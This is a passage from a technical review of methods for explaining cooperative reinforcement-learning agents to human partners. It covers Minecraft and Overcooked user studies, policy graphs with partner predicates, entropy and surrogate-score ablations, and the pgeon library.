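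The second experiment tested whether this knowledge helped people to build faster. Thirty people each built the house three times, once with each form of explanation and once without. They believed they were working with three different robots, but the program was the same each time. For half of them, the explanations also showed what the robot had inferred about their activity. Paleja and colleagues then used the players' solo building times to divide them into 13 novices and 17 experts. Even the novices had at least 20 hours' experience of the game.

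Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. The tree had been best for prediction when people were only watching, but it did not speed up either group when they had a house to build. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a helpful robot, and that reading about it took more attention than it saved.

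Experts were also slower when the display included the robot's inference about them than when it showed only the robot's own choices. Novices showed no significant difference. This comparison is the closest thing here to a test of answering "What did you take me to be doing?" during play, and the result is discouraging. But the display with the inference also gave people more to read, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the information itself.

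There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The groups were small, and the split into novices and experts seems to have come from clusters the researchers noticed in the data. The robot followed a hand-written program and couldn't do the person's job, so the results might differ for two equally capable cooks. Players as a whole rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, so a designer who relied on ratings would probably have chosen the tree, even though it hadn't made players build any faster.

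Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking experiment used a trained agent with the same abilities as its partner. Most of the players were experienced gamers, and the average self-rated familiarity with video games was 8.1 out of 10. In a pilot with eight students, constant announcements overwhelmed people, so in the final version the agent made them only when the person was in the way, or when it was about to take an essential step, had walked a long way, or changed subtask. Announcements were at least six seconds apart, and at ten timesteps a second the agent could reconsider its subtask about 60 times in that gap.

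The announcements did not significantly change the scores, but they may have affected how quickly people improved. Players who received them gained 9.3 points per session, compared with 4.6 for the others (p = 0.087). Straight lines fitted to the group averages rise from about 100 to 128 points for players with announcements, and from about 118 to 132 for the others. If the difference in improvement is real, most of it seems to come from the players with announcements catching up after a worse start.

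People felt a considerably weaker bond with the talking agent. Their average rating was 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who read the announcements and 4.7 for people who had none. The last two averages did not differ significantly. Several of the readers hadn't noticed the text until the later sessions, so it had less chance to annoy them.

Explanations in *Minecraft* had the opposite effect, and even the short phrase made people feel closer to the robot. This may be because the robot finished each job before choosing another, so "Craft Axe" stayed true until the axe was done, unlike many of the cooking agent's announcements. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested this possibility directly.

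Some players wanted a different kind of information. One told Fernandes and Sardinha that the agent cooperated, because it worked towards the team's goal and announced its next action, but that the player couldn't coordinate with it. The agent could only guess what the player wanted, and the player couldn't tell it to do anything else. The player would have liked to divide up the tasks. That is in effect a question about who does what and in what order, which announcing the current subtask doesn't answer.

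The cooking interface in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) partly addresses this by displaying the assistant's next action and giving the player a command for instructing it. The same study found that knowing a partner's capabilities is not enough to predict their behaviour when several strategies are equally good. Our two cooks can each carry an onion or a dish, so a list of their abilities wouldn't show who will fetch which. If both guess wrong, they may each bring a dish for the same soup, which *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives as an example of wasted work.

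Showing people what the agent will do next may be more useful than naming its current subtask. Fernandes and Sardinha describe a system by Wang and colleagues that learned from recordings to predict an Overcooked agent's next actions and showed the predictions to the agent's human partner. That system did improve coordination, without access to the agent's internal workings. The agents and displays were different, so this is only a hint that people benefit more from answers about what the agent will do next.

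### Matching the answer to the moment

Sanneman and Shah distinguish two limits: how much information a person can take in from one explanation, and how many explanations they can take in over a period of time. The short phrase in *Minecraft* stayed within the first limit for novices, and the six-second gap in the kitchen was meant to respect the second. Experienced players may need a longer gap, or an explanation only when they ask for one.

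A reasonable default is to tell a teammate in the middle of a task the agent's next action in a few words, and to warn them when the agent is about to abandon something they are relying on. The agent should stick to an announced action long enough for the announcement to be useful, or the interface should withdraw the announcement. Questions about misunderstandings and the division of work can wait for a break. An operator needs to know how the work is divided while the task is running, and what would make the agent switch. Developers and auditors, who have time to examine counts and reruns, can use all eight questions.

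Designers can check such choices by stopping the task at random moments and asking people what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sanneman and Shah recommend this method, and Paleja and colleagues used a version of it in their first experiment. Better predictions didn't lead to faster building there, so designers also have to measure how well the team does with and without the explanation.

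The check should also include several kinds of partner. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a car that drives well on motorways but less well in cities, so its users need to know where to trust it. A cooperative agent's reliability can similarly vary with its partner. An operator or auditor who reads that the agent "leaves the onions to its partner" needs to know which partners that description is based on.

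## Building a policy graph that describes the partner

Most of the eight questions need counts from recordings, and a policy graph organises those counts. Each node is a situation described in predicates. Each edge leads to a next situation and is labelled with an action and the probability that the agent took that action and ended up there. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to pairs of cooks in Overcooked-AI. Two of the ten predicates describe the partner, so the graphs can include it.

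### From recordings to a graph

The builder first runs the trained agent with a partner and records every timestep. Domènech i Vila and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 timesteps in each of the five standard kitchens, for a total of up to 600,000 timesteps per kitchen. They used a partner that had trained alongside the agent, while Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, in *Explainable agents adapt to Human behaviour*, used one that imitated human players.

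Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise keeping the raw recordings, because the questions may change and the builder may want to try other predicates. For a cooperative agent, this means saving the partner's position, direction, hands and action at every timestep, even if the first graph uses none of them.

A program called a discretiser then translates each moment into predicates. Moments with the same values share one description, s, which becomes a node. The builder goes through each episode in order and counts how often each description occurs, and how often each action a leads from it to each next description s′. The graph stores two probabilities based on these counts:

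P(s) = N(s) / N

P(s′, a|s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s)

N is the number of recorded moments, N(s) is the number that fit description s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of times the agent took action a in s and s′ came next. (The last moment of an episode has no successor, so the second formula leaves it out.)

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 recorded moments fit the description "the pot needs one more onion, the agent's hands are empty, and the partner holds an onion". P(s) is then 0.005. If the dishes are to the left, the counts might look like this:

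| Agent's action | What is different at the next timestep | Count | P(s′, a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The agent is nearer the dishes | 40 | 0.8 |
| Left | The agent is nearer the dishes, and the partner's onion is in the pot | 5 | 0.1 |
| Stay | Nothing | 5 | 0.1 |

The first two rows add up to a 0.9 probability that the agent goes left. When it does, the pot has a one in nine chance of filling up at that moment. The partner fills the pot, but edges carry only the agent's action, so the partner's action appears as a change in the next description. Without a predicate for the partner's hands, the graph would show the pot filling up but not where the onion came from.

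To calculate what happens over several steps, one multiplies the probabilities along a path. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, point out that this relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the current description and not on earlier ones. This can easily be false for a cooperative agent. The cooking program that waits six timesteps for its partner behaves differently on the seventh, even if every predicate still has the same value.

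### The ten Overcooked predicates

Domènech i Vila and colleagues describe each moment with these predicates:

| Predicate | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| held | What the agent is holding | Onion, tomato, dish, soup, nothing (5) |
| pot_state | The pot | Empty, partly filled, cooking, finished (4) |
| onion_pos, tomato_pos, dish_pos, pot_pos, service_pos, soup_pos | The next action on the quickest way to each of these things | Up, down, left, right, interact, stay (6 each) |
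| **held_partner** | What the partner is holding | Same as for "held" (5) |
| **partner_zone** | The partner's direction from the agent | Eight compass directions (8) |

partner_zone is north, south, east or west only when the two cooks share a row or column. Otherwise it is a diagonal, so "north-east" covers both a partner one diagonal step away and one in the far corner.

The pot state names can cause confusion. In the 2024 list, "Cooking" means a full pot whose soup isn't ready, and "Waiting" means a pot that needs more onions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues swapped these meanings in 2025. They also removed tomatoes from the list, since these kitchens don't use them, and gave each pot its own predicates.

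### Why the graphs are so small

Without the partner predicates, the list allows 5 × 4 × 6⁶ = 933,120 different descriptions. Adding held_partner multiplies this by 5 and partner_zone by 8, for a total of 37,324,800. A second pot with its own state and direction would multiply the total by 24, to almost 900 million. The recordings contain at most 600,000 moments per kitchen, so they couldn't cover even the 933,120 descriptions that leave out the partner.

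The graphs that Domènech i Vila and colleagues obtained were far smaller. The table gives the number of nodes:

| Layout | No partner predicates | held_partner only | partner_zone only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 475 | 884 | 1,045 | 1,734 |
| unident_s | 202 | 464 | 422 | 900 |
| random0 | 1,793 | 3,089 | 2,696 | 4,392 |
| random1 | 2,663 | 5,016 | 5,256 | 8,566 |
| random3 | 2,195 | 3,613 | 3,536 | 5,436 |

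One reason is that most combinations of values are impossible. CoGrid's map of the "simple" kitchen has six floor tiles, and a cook can face four ways, which gives at most 24 combinations of place and direction. When nothing is lying on the counters, each combination determines the next step to the onions, the dishes, the pot and the serving counter. With four things to hold and four pot states, there are at most about 384 descriptions. The graph without partner predicates has 475 nodes, and items left on counters probably account for the difference.

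The partner predicates multiply the number of nodes by 2.4 to 4.5, instead of 40, for similar reasons. No partner ever holds a tomato. In "unident_s" and "random0", the cooks stay on opposite sides of a counter, so a partner on the left can only be to the west, north-west or south-west. The cooks' habits narrow the range further. In "simple", one trained cook always filled the pot and the other always served, so each saw its partner carrying only some of the items.

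The graphs are also small because each agent played with only one partner. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar partners put self-play agents into situations the agents have never encountered. Many of those situations would be missing from a graph recorded with the usual partner. The 1,734 nodes for "simple" therefore describe how the agent behaves with that partner, and a different partner could add many more.

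Even a graph with a few thousand nodes can have too little data for some of them. If all 1,500 episodes ran for 400 timesteps, the "simple" graph without partner predicates would average about 1,260 moments per node. With both partner predicates the average falls to about 350, and in "random1" it is only 70. Many nodes will have far fewer, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that the situations most in need of explanation are often rare. The builder should therefore report how many moments an answer is based on as well as the probability.

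### Greedy and stochastic graphs

After counting, the builder can keep all of the agent's actions in each situation or only the most common one. Domènech i Vila and colleagues call the full version a stochastic policy graph and the reduced version a greedy one. In the example above, the stochastic graph would record that the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1, while the greedy graph would record only that it goes left.

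A greedy graph is easier to read and filters out the stray moves that trained agents often make, but it can hide the partner's influence. Suppose the invented cook, which fetches whichever item its partner isn't carrying, fetched a dish 51 times and an onion 49 times. Without held_partner, the greedy graph shows an agent that always fetches a dish. The stochastic graph shows an almost even split, which at least suggests that a predicate is missing. Adding held_partner makes the two graphs match.

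Domènech i Vila and colleagues recommend stochastic graphs for explanations. They built surrogate agents that choose actions by looking them up in the graph. The greedy agents did very well in some kitchens but stopped working properly in others.

### Situations missing from the graph

The surrogate agents also show how complete the graphs are. Over 500 further episodes in "random1", the stochastic surrogate with both partner predicates reached 1,260 situations that were not among the graph's 8,566 nodes. It spent only 3.2% of its time in them, so the graph covers common situations much better than rare ones. Greedy surrogates usually met fewer new situations, but one in "random0" spent 30.6% of its time in just 37 new situations, presumably because it got stuck.

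When the current situation is missing from the graph, the surrogate looks for a similar one. Domènech i Vila and colleagues measure similarity by counting the predicates that differ. If a situation in the graph differs in only one predicate, the surrogate uses that situation's probabilities. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The researchers use a similar rule to answer people's questions, so an explanation may describe a slightly different situation from the one asked about.

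This is risky for partner predicates, because the rule treats every difference as equally important. Suppose the invented cook's partner holds an onion, but the graph contains only an otherwise identical situation in which the partner holds a dish. The two situations differ in one predicate, so the rule matches them and predicts that the cook will fetch an onion, when it will actually fetch a dish.

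The same rule can reject a harmless match. In one example from Domènech i Vila and colleagues, the agent takes one step to the right and four predicates change: the next steps towards the onions, the pot and the soup, and the partner's direction. By this measure, a one-tile difference in the agent's position is larger than a difference in which item the partner holds.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that measures accounting for the meaning of predicates could give better explanations. A simple precaution would be to reject any match that changes what the partner is holding. The explanation should also include a note when it is based on a similar situation instead of the one in question.

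### Choosing predicates for the partner

**Relative or absolute position.** The value of partner_zone depends on where both cooks are. In the example above, it changed from south to south-west when the agent stepped right, which would happen even if the partner stood still. Relative directions help explain how the agent avoids collisions, but they are less useful for explaining who will use which piece of equipment.

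Compass directions can give the partner's position precisely in a very small kitchen. In the "simple" layout, the only floor tile south-west of an agent standing below the pot is the one next to the dishes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) could therefore suggest why an agent below the pot, already holding a dish, often gave up on serving the soup: its partner might have been about to take a dish too. In a larger kitchen, "south-west" could mean many different places.

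An absolute predicate such as "the partner is next to the dishes" would be clearer there. It doesn't have to make the graph larger, since the six floor tiles in "simple" are fewer than the eight compass directions. A predicate could also compare the two cooks. "The partner is closer to the pot than the agent" has only two values and helps explain why the agent leaves the pot to its partner.

Both published partner predicates describe the present moment, so they can't distinguish a partner who is carrying an onion towards the pot from one who has been standing still with it. The predicate "the partner has not moved for six timesteps" would distinguish them, and one like it could also help when the Markov property fails. Summarising the past is better than listing it, because a partner's last five actions can form 7,776 sequences.

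A predicate about the partner can describe its physical state, such as "the partner holds an onion", or its role, such as "the partner is filling the pot". Roles are closer to how people talk about shared work, and one role can replace several physical predicates. The robot in the *Minecraft* experiments used only three roles for its human partner: building, chopping and crafting.

However, assigning a role requires interpretation. A partner with an onion may be taking it to the pot, passing it across a counter or moving it out of the way. The builder should therefore define each role by a rule that others can check, such as "the partner put at least two of the last three onions into the pot". Physical predicates are a safer starting point, and the builder can add roles later from the same recordings.

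The two published predicates leave out several other things that may matter:

- *Facing direction.* Overcooked-AI reports which way each cook is facing, so this information was available. A partner who holds an onion and faces the pot can add it with one action, while a partner facing the other way can't. Including all four directions would raise the number of possible descriptions to about 149 million, but a predicate for whether the partner is facing the pot would only double it.
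- *Recent moves.* These can show whether the partner is approaching something or waiting.
- *Aim.* Recordings don't contain the partner's aim, so the builder has to infer it, which raises problems of its own.
- *Habits.* A graph that pools skilled and unskilled partners would blur choices like those of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive agent. The builder can make a separate graph for each partner, or add a predicate that identifies the partner or its type.

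Including all of these would leave too little data for some nodes, so it makes sense to start with the question the explanation has to answer. What the partner was holding may be enough to explain why the agent fetched a dish, while the partner's position and direction are probably more useful for explaining why the agent stopped in a corridor.

### Choosing by hand or automatically

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want the person who needs the explanation to propose the predicates, since that person has to understand them. Anyone can do this, but people who know the task are likely to find good predicates in fewer attempts. People who have worked with a cooperative agent would also be worth asking, because they may have noticed that it reacts to something the builder overlooked.

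Software can also group situations automatically. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a method by Liu and colleagues that uses a decision tree to separate situations in which the agent acts differently. This is promising for describing partners because the tree could identify a fact about the partner that changes the agent's choice, even if nobody had thought of it, as long as the tree's input includes that fact.

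However, the results can be hard to understand. A decision tree may divide a quantity into "high" and "low" at a threshold that means nothing to people. *Attention-Based State Space Abstraction* groups situations by which parts of the input matter to the policy. With enough groups, each one often corresponds to a single action, but the groups have names like "H0" and "H4", and somebody has to work out what they mean. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* shows the problem on a map of several rooms. Its own method puts each room roughly into one group, but two other methods group together positions scattered across the map, which makes the groups hard for people to follow.

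The two approaches can be combined. If a decision tree splits the recordings by whether the partner is more than 2.3 tiles from the pot, the builder could replace that condition with "the partner is within two steps of the pot" and check whether the new predicate separates the agent's actions about as well.

### The pgeon library

Builders can use pgeon, a free Python library, instead of writing the counting software themselves. *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour* (Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2024) presents the library, which builds policy graphs, displays them, answers questions from them and turns them into surrogate agents. It can run the agent itself or read existing recordings from a file.

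The commands on the package page (PyPI's *pgeon-xai*) differ from those on the developers' page (HPAI-BSC's *pgeon / pgeon-xai*), but in both cases the user supplies the discretiser and so decides whether the graph describes the partner. HPAI-BSC's *ipg4av* extends the library to real traffic, building policy graphs from recordings of driving.

Because the discretiser is separate from the recordings, a builder can make several graphs of the same behaviour and compare them. The code that Tormos and colleagues released for their experiments with the imitation human offers four predicate lists: one with neither partner predicate, two with only one of them, and one with both.

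## Measuring what partner predicates add

Partner predicates leave fewer recorded moments to support each answer, so a builder needs to know how much they improve the graph. One test has a surrogate agent play and compares its score with the original agent's. The other calculates how much the predicates reduce uncertainty about the agent's next action.

### The score test and the entropy test

In the score test, the surrogate takes the original agent's place and picks its actions from the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare the two by the difference in their average scores:

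ΔR = E[original's score] − E[surrogate's score].

The reasoning is that the facts an agent needs to choose its actions also explain those actions. If the surrogate plays badly without a partner predicate and well with it, the graph without the predicate was missing something important about the partner.

The score test requires access to the game. The entropy test needs only recordings, so an outside auditor can use it too. The action entropy of a graph is the uncertainty about the agent's action at each node, averaged over the nodes according to how often they occur:

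Hₐ = −Σₛ P(s) Σₐ P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s).

Write A for the agent's action, D for the predicates that leave out the partner, and Q for the partner predicates. The fall in action entropy when Q joins the description is

I(A; Q | D) = Hₐ(D) − Hₐ(D, Q).

Information theorists call this quantity conditional mutual information. It is the number of bits of information the partner predicates add about the action for someone who already knows the rest of the description. For the invented cook, whose choice depends entirely on what its partner is holding, it is 1 bit.

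A small fall in action entropy proves nothing, because it can occur by chance. Suppose a node occurs only twice in the recordings. The agent went left when the partner was to the north, and right when the partner was to the south. The node has 1 bit of action entropy. Adding the partner's direction splits it into two nodes with one action each, so the entropy drops to 0, even if the agent chose its actions at random. When two graphs come from the same recordings, extra predicates can never raise the measured action entropy, so the builder has to check whether the fall is larger than chance would produce.

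World entropy, the uncertainty about the next situation once the action is known, usually rises when partner predicates are added, because the graph has more to predict. For example, a graph with a predicate for the partner's hands also has to predict what the partner will be holding next.

### Surrogates with and without partner predicates

An ablation is an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute. Domènech i Vila and colleagues ran one on their Overcooked graphs. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes per kitchen, with neither partner predicate, either one alone, or both. They made a greedy and a stochastic surrogate from each graph, 40 surrogates in all, and tested them on 500 further episodes.

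In most kitchens, the surrogates did not need partner predicates to score well. The exception was "random0", where neither cook can manage alone and the surrogates needed partner_zone. In "simple", "random1" and "random3", partner_zone was not necessary, but it raised the typical score of some surrogates or made their scores more consistent.

Greedy surrogates, which always take the most common action, beat the original agents in "simple" and "unident_s". In "random1" they stopped working properly, while the stochastic surrogates scored almost as well as the original agents. A plausible reason is that "random1" is a narrow, ring-shaped corridor. A blocked greedy surrogate will repeat the same step as long as its description of the situation stays the same, but a stochastic one will eventually try something else. Such a failure comes from discarding the rarer actions, so anyone comparing predicate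 sets should use stochastic surrogates.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues also calculated the probability each graph gave to the original agent's own games. The graphs without partner predicates scored best in all five kitchens. However, the measure multiplies the probability of each action by the probability of the next situation, and a graph that describes the partner has more to predict about that situation. It therefore scores worse even if it predicts the agent's actions better, so the result is not good evidence against describing the partner. Judging an explanation of the agent requires separating the two probabilities.

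### Action entropy in three kitchens

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues made that separation in a second ablation, which compared three agents. They again used 1,500 recorded episodes, 500 test runs and the same four sets of predicates. PPO Agent 1, from the earlier experiment, was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, alongside another learning agent in a self-play style. The human-collaborating agent trained alongside a program that imitates human players. The third agent picks its actions at random. The table shows their action entropy in bits.

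| Kitchen | Agent | No partner predicates | held_partner | partner_zone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | PPO Agent 1 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| simple | Human-collaborating | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| simple | Random | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.54 |
| random0 | PPO Agent 1 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| random0 | Human-collaborating | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| random0 | Random | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
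| unident_s | PPO Agent 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| unident_s | Human-collaborating | 1.86 | 1.76 | 1.85 | 1.74 |
| unident_s | Random | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

Adding partner predicates reduces uncertainty about the next action most for PPO Agent 1 in "simple", from 1.68 to 1.43 bits. This is equivalent to going from 3.2 equally likely actions to 2.7. World entropy rose from 0.44 to 1.02 bits, so total uncertainty increased, and anyone judging by the total alone would have rejected the partner predicates.

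The random agent is a useful control. It cannot depend on its partner, so any fall in its action entropy must come from chance. In "simple" it fell by 0.03 bits, and in the other two kitchens by 0.01. (The paper gives each random action a probability of 20%, but 2.58 bits is the entropy of six equally likely actions, which have a probability of about 17% each.)

A standard statistical approximation gives a similar answer for the trained agents. With six possible actions, chance lowers the measured entropy by up to about 3.6 bits times the number of extra nodes, divided by the number of recorded moments. PPO Agent 1's graph for "simple" grew from 475 nodes to 1,734, and the recordings contain about 600,000 moments, so the approximation predicts that chance explains less than 0.01 bits of the measured 0.25-bit fall.

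Builders can also make a control from their own recordings by shuffling the partner's values among moments that otherwise share the same description, then recalculating the action entropy. The shuffled graph has the same nodes and the same number of moments in each, but no link between partner and action. Because moments close together in a game tend to be alike, this control probably understates how far entropy can fall by chance, so a fall only slightly larger than the shuffled graph's is weak evidence.

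The two partner predicates together removed between 6% and 15% of the trained agents' action entropy, so they carry some information about what the agents do, but not much. Some of the remaining entropy may depend on facts about the partner that neither predicate records, such as which way it is facing. Some is probably noise, since Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues stopped training before the agents' behaviour had settled, and the agents still made erratic moves.

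The partner_zone predicate is a relative direction, so it also carries some information about where the agent is standing. Part of the 0.18 bits it removed for PPO Agent 1 in "simple" could therefore come from the agent's own position. Adding a predicate for the agent's own tile to both graphs would show whether this is the case.

### The predicate that decided the score

The surrogates' scores give a different picture of which predicate matters.

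| Kitchen | Agent | Original | No partner predicates | held_partner | partner_zone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | PPO Agent 1 | 388 | 368 | 372 | 380 | 384 |
| simple | Human-collaborating | 251 | 190 | 217 | 226 | 244 |
| random0 | PPO Agent 1 | 395 | 375 | 379 | 383 | 375 |
| random0 | Human-collaborating | 108 | 0 | 0 | 109 | 117 |
| unident_s | PPO Agent 1 | 758 | 750 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
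| unident_s | Human-collaborating | 102 | 89 | 91 | 89 | 88 |

These scores are the original agents' scores plus the published differences. By the formula for ΔR, a surrogate that does worse than the original should have a positive difference, but the published table has the opposite sign, so the differences are added here rather than subtracted. For example, the human-collaborating agent in "random0" scored 107.99, and the table lists a difference of −107.99 for two of its surrogates. Under the formula, both surrogates would have scored exactly twice as much as the original, whereas reversing the sign gives them scores of zero.

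In "simple", both tests give the same result. Each partner predicate lowers the human-collaborating agent's action entropy and raises its surrogate's score, and using both predicates works best. The surrogate scores 24% below the original agent without them and 3% below it with them. Tormos and colleagues had also concluded in 2023 that a policy graph can stand in for an agent trained with an imitation human if the graph's predicates cover the collaboration.

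In "random0", the tests rank the predicates differently. For the human-collaborating agent, held_partner lowered action entropy by 0.13 bits and partner_zone lowered it by only 0.05. A builder who could include only one partner predicate and went by entropy would choose held_partner, but the resulting surrogate delivered no soup in 500 episodes. The surrogate with partner_zone instead scored 108.6, as good as the original.

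The likely reason is that action entropy is an average over time, and this agent spent most of its time waiting. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report that in "random0" the agent had no onion to put in the pot about 80% of the time, because the imitation human was slow to pass things over. A predicate that helps predict what the agent does while it waits can lower the average a good deal without helping the surrogate to cook. Another predicate may matter only at a few moments but make the difference in whether any soup gets served.

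This explanation is a guess, because nobody has traced where the failed surrogates went wrong. The result also comes from one trained agent and one graph for each set of predicates. PPO Agent 1 in the same kitchen does not support it, since its surrogate lost at most 20 of 395 points whichever predicates it had. Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that surrogates of the same pair of agents needed partner_zone there, which is hard to reconcile with such a small loss. Their conclusion may rest mainly on the greedy surrogates, one of which got stuck when it had only held_partner, while Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe surrogates that sample from the graph's probabilities.

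Small differences in PPO Agent 1's rows also mean little. All twelve losses are whole percentages of the original's score, from 1% to 5%, so they seem to come from rounded figures. In "unident_s" the loss is 1% with every set, and rounding would have hidden any smaller effect of the partner predicates.

### Why entropy can miss rare but decisive situations

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use an imaginary traffic light to show how an average can mislead. At each step the light is yellow with probability 0.50, red with probability 0.45 and green with probability 0.05, whatever the agent does. The agent can go up, down, left or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red earns a penalty, and nothing else affects the reward. The agent plays perfectly, going up on green, left on yellow, and left, down or right with equal probability on red.

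Now suppose a graph can have only two nodes. One graph separates green from the other two colours, and the other graph separates red from the rest.

In the graph that separates green, the action on green is certain. The other node covers 95% of the time. The agent goes left there with probability (0.50 + 0.15)/0.95 = 0.68, and down or right with probability 0.16 each, which gives 1.22 bits. The average for the whole graph is 0.95 × 1.22 = 1.15 bits.

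In the graph that separates red, the three equally likely actions on red give 1.58 bits. The agent is in the node for yellow and green 55% of the time. It goes left there with probability 0.91 and up with probability 0.09, which gives 0.44 bits. The average is 0.45 × 1.58 + 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.95 bits.

(The paper prints 0.89 and 0.71 bits, which do not follow from the probabilities it states. The red light alone contributes 0.71 bits to the second graph, so the other node may have dropped out of the calculation. The order of the two graphs is the same either way.)

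The graph that separates red is therefore better by action entropy. But its surrogate can't distinguish green from yellow, so it goes up on green only one time in eleven and misses the other rewards. The surrogate from the other graph collects them all. Green is so rare that it hardly affects the average entropy, but the agent's whole score depends on it. Similarly, an agent's score in a kitchen could depend on the few moments when a soup is ready and the partner is in the way.

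One remedy is to average over nodes without weighting them by how often they occur. This picks the right graph here, with 0.61 bits against 1.01. It is risky with real recordings, though, because a node that occurs only once always has an entropy of 0. Adding predicates creates many such nodes, so the unweighted average can improve simply because there are fewer observations per node.

Another remedy is to look only at situations where the agent nearly always does the same thing, but this can miss situations that matter. At the red light, the agent's action is as uncertain as it gets in this example, yet it is critical that the agent never goes up. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues prefer to ask people which outcomes they care about and then test the graph on those. Even this didn't single out partner_zone in "random0", where the reliability of attributed intentions differed little between the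 four sets of predicates.

The score test revealed the problem in both examples, so a builder who can run the game should use it alongside entropy. A predicate that clearly lowers action entropy but leaves the score unchanged may still belong in the graph. Stepping aside for a partner might not affect the score, for example, but somebody may still ask why the agent did it.

### Limits of the score test

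A surrogate can match the original agent's score while acting differently. Domènech i Vila and colleagues report an earlier trial of the policy-graph method on Cartpole, a one-player game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The original agent kept the pole up in 78.65% of games and its surrogate in 78.16%, but the average movement of the cart under the two policies correlated at only 0.26. The pole's speed and rotation correlated better, at 0.55. If the surrogate is used to explain why the cart moved left at a given moment, the explanation could therefore be wrong about the original.

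The same trial included a stricter check. At each step, a hybrid agent chose at random whether to take the original's action or the surrogate's. It succeeded in 72.95% of games, compared with 5.54% when random actions replaced the surrogate's. Two policies with conflicting plans would probably have interfered with each other, so the result suggests that the surrogate's moves were at least compatible with the original's. Nobody seems to have tried this check with a cooperative agent, though it would be easy to add to the score test.

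Another problem is that the score in a shared task measures the pair's joint performance. In "unident_s", the human-collaborating agent had failed to learn the task, and the imitation human made and served every soup by itself. The surrogates still kept between 87% and 89% of the score, and those percentages alone would have made them look like fairly good copies of the agent.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call that agent's behaviour random, but its action entropy was 1.86 bits, well below the 2.58 bits of a truly random agent, and held_partner lowered it by a further 0.10 bits. Its actions apparently varied with what its partner was holding, without any useful effect. A partner predicate can therefore be informative even about an agent that isn't meaningfully cooperating.

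A builder should also be suspicious of a surrogate that outscores the original. Domènech i Vila and colleagues describe their successful greedy surrogates as distilled versions of the original with the noise removed. Removing the noise can improve performance, but a surrogate that never drops dishes can't be used to explain why the original dropped one. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign that the graph may have captured a different policy. Their surrogate with both partner predicates beat the human-collaborating agent in "random0" by 8.6 points. If its scores varied as much as the original's, that difference is about three standard errors over 500 episodes, so it was probably not due to chance.

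Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues argue more broadly in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that team rewards alone can obscure how cooperative agents behave. For a surrogate, the obvious supplement is to compare its actions with the original agent's. The builder shows both agents the same recorded situations, taken from games that weren't used to build the graph, and counts how often they choose the same action. The builder keeps a separate count for situations that differ only in what the partner is doing.

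Even perfect agreement between the surrogate and the original would not show why the original chose its actions, because the surrogate may use the partner's position where the original uses something correlated with it. Other kinds of surrogate have the same limitation. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) builds decision trees for agents including a medic and an engineer in a simulated rescue, and notes that such a tree does not explicitly model causality.

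### Later studies

Both ablations used small agents from 2022 to 2024. Domènech i Vila and colleagues trained theirs for a million timesteps per kitchen, each with only one partner. Adding partner predicates might reduce action entropy much more for an agent that adjusts to its partner's skill or speed, but only if the predicates describe those traits.

No replication with newer agents appears to have been published. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues returned to the same agents in 2025, in "simple" and "random0", but used both partner predicates throughout, so that study doesn't show what happens without them. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the method to driving, with predicates for things like nearby pedestrians and objects ahead. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested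 explanations of cooperative agents on people. Their summaries of task order and cooperation, together with answers to individual questions, significantly improved people's ability to answer questions about the agents. This is evidence that such explanations are useful, but it doesn't isolate what the information about partners contributed.

The readable cooking programs of Chirra and colleagues would be good subjects for a new ablation. A researcher could record the programs' games, run both tests without looking at the code, and then read the code to check whether the predicates that tested as important are the ones the programs use.

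## Answering what, when and why-not questions

A policy graph can contain thousands of probabilities, but someone asking about a dish wants an answer of a sentence or two. Domènech i Vila and colleagues adapted three procedures from Hayes and Shah that use the graph to answer what the agent will do in a situation, when it takes a particular action, and why it didn't take one. Tormos and colleagues included all three in the pgeon library. Questions about the agent's aims need a different calculation.

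### "What will you do in these situations?"

The person asking names one situation or a whole set of them. "The agent holds soup", for example, covers every node in which the agent holds soup. The program collects the nodes X that fit and averages their action probabilities, giving more weight to nodes that occurred more often:

P(a|X) = Σₛ P(s) P(a|s) / Σₛ P(s), with both sums over the nodes s in X.

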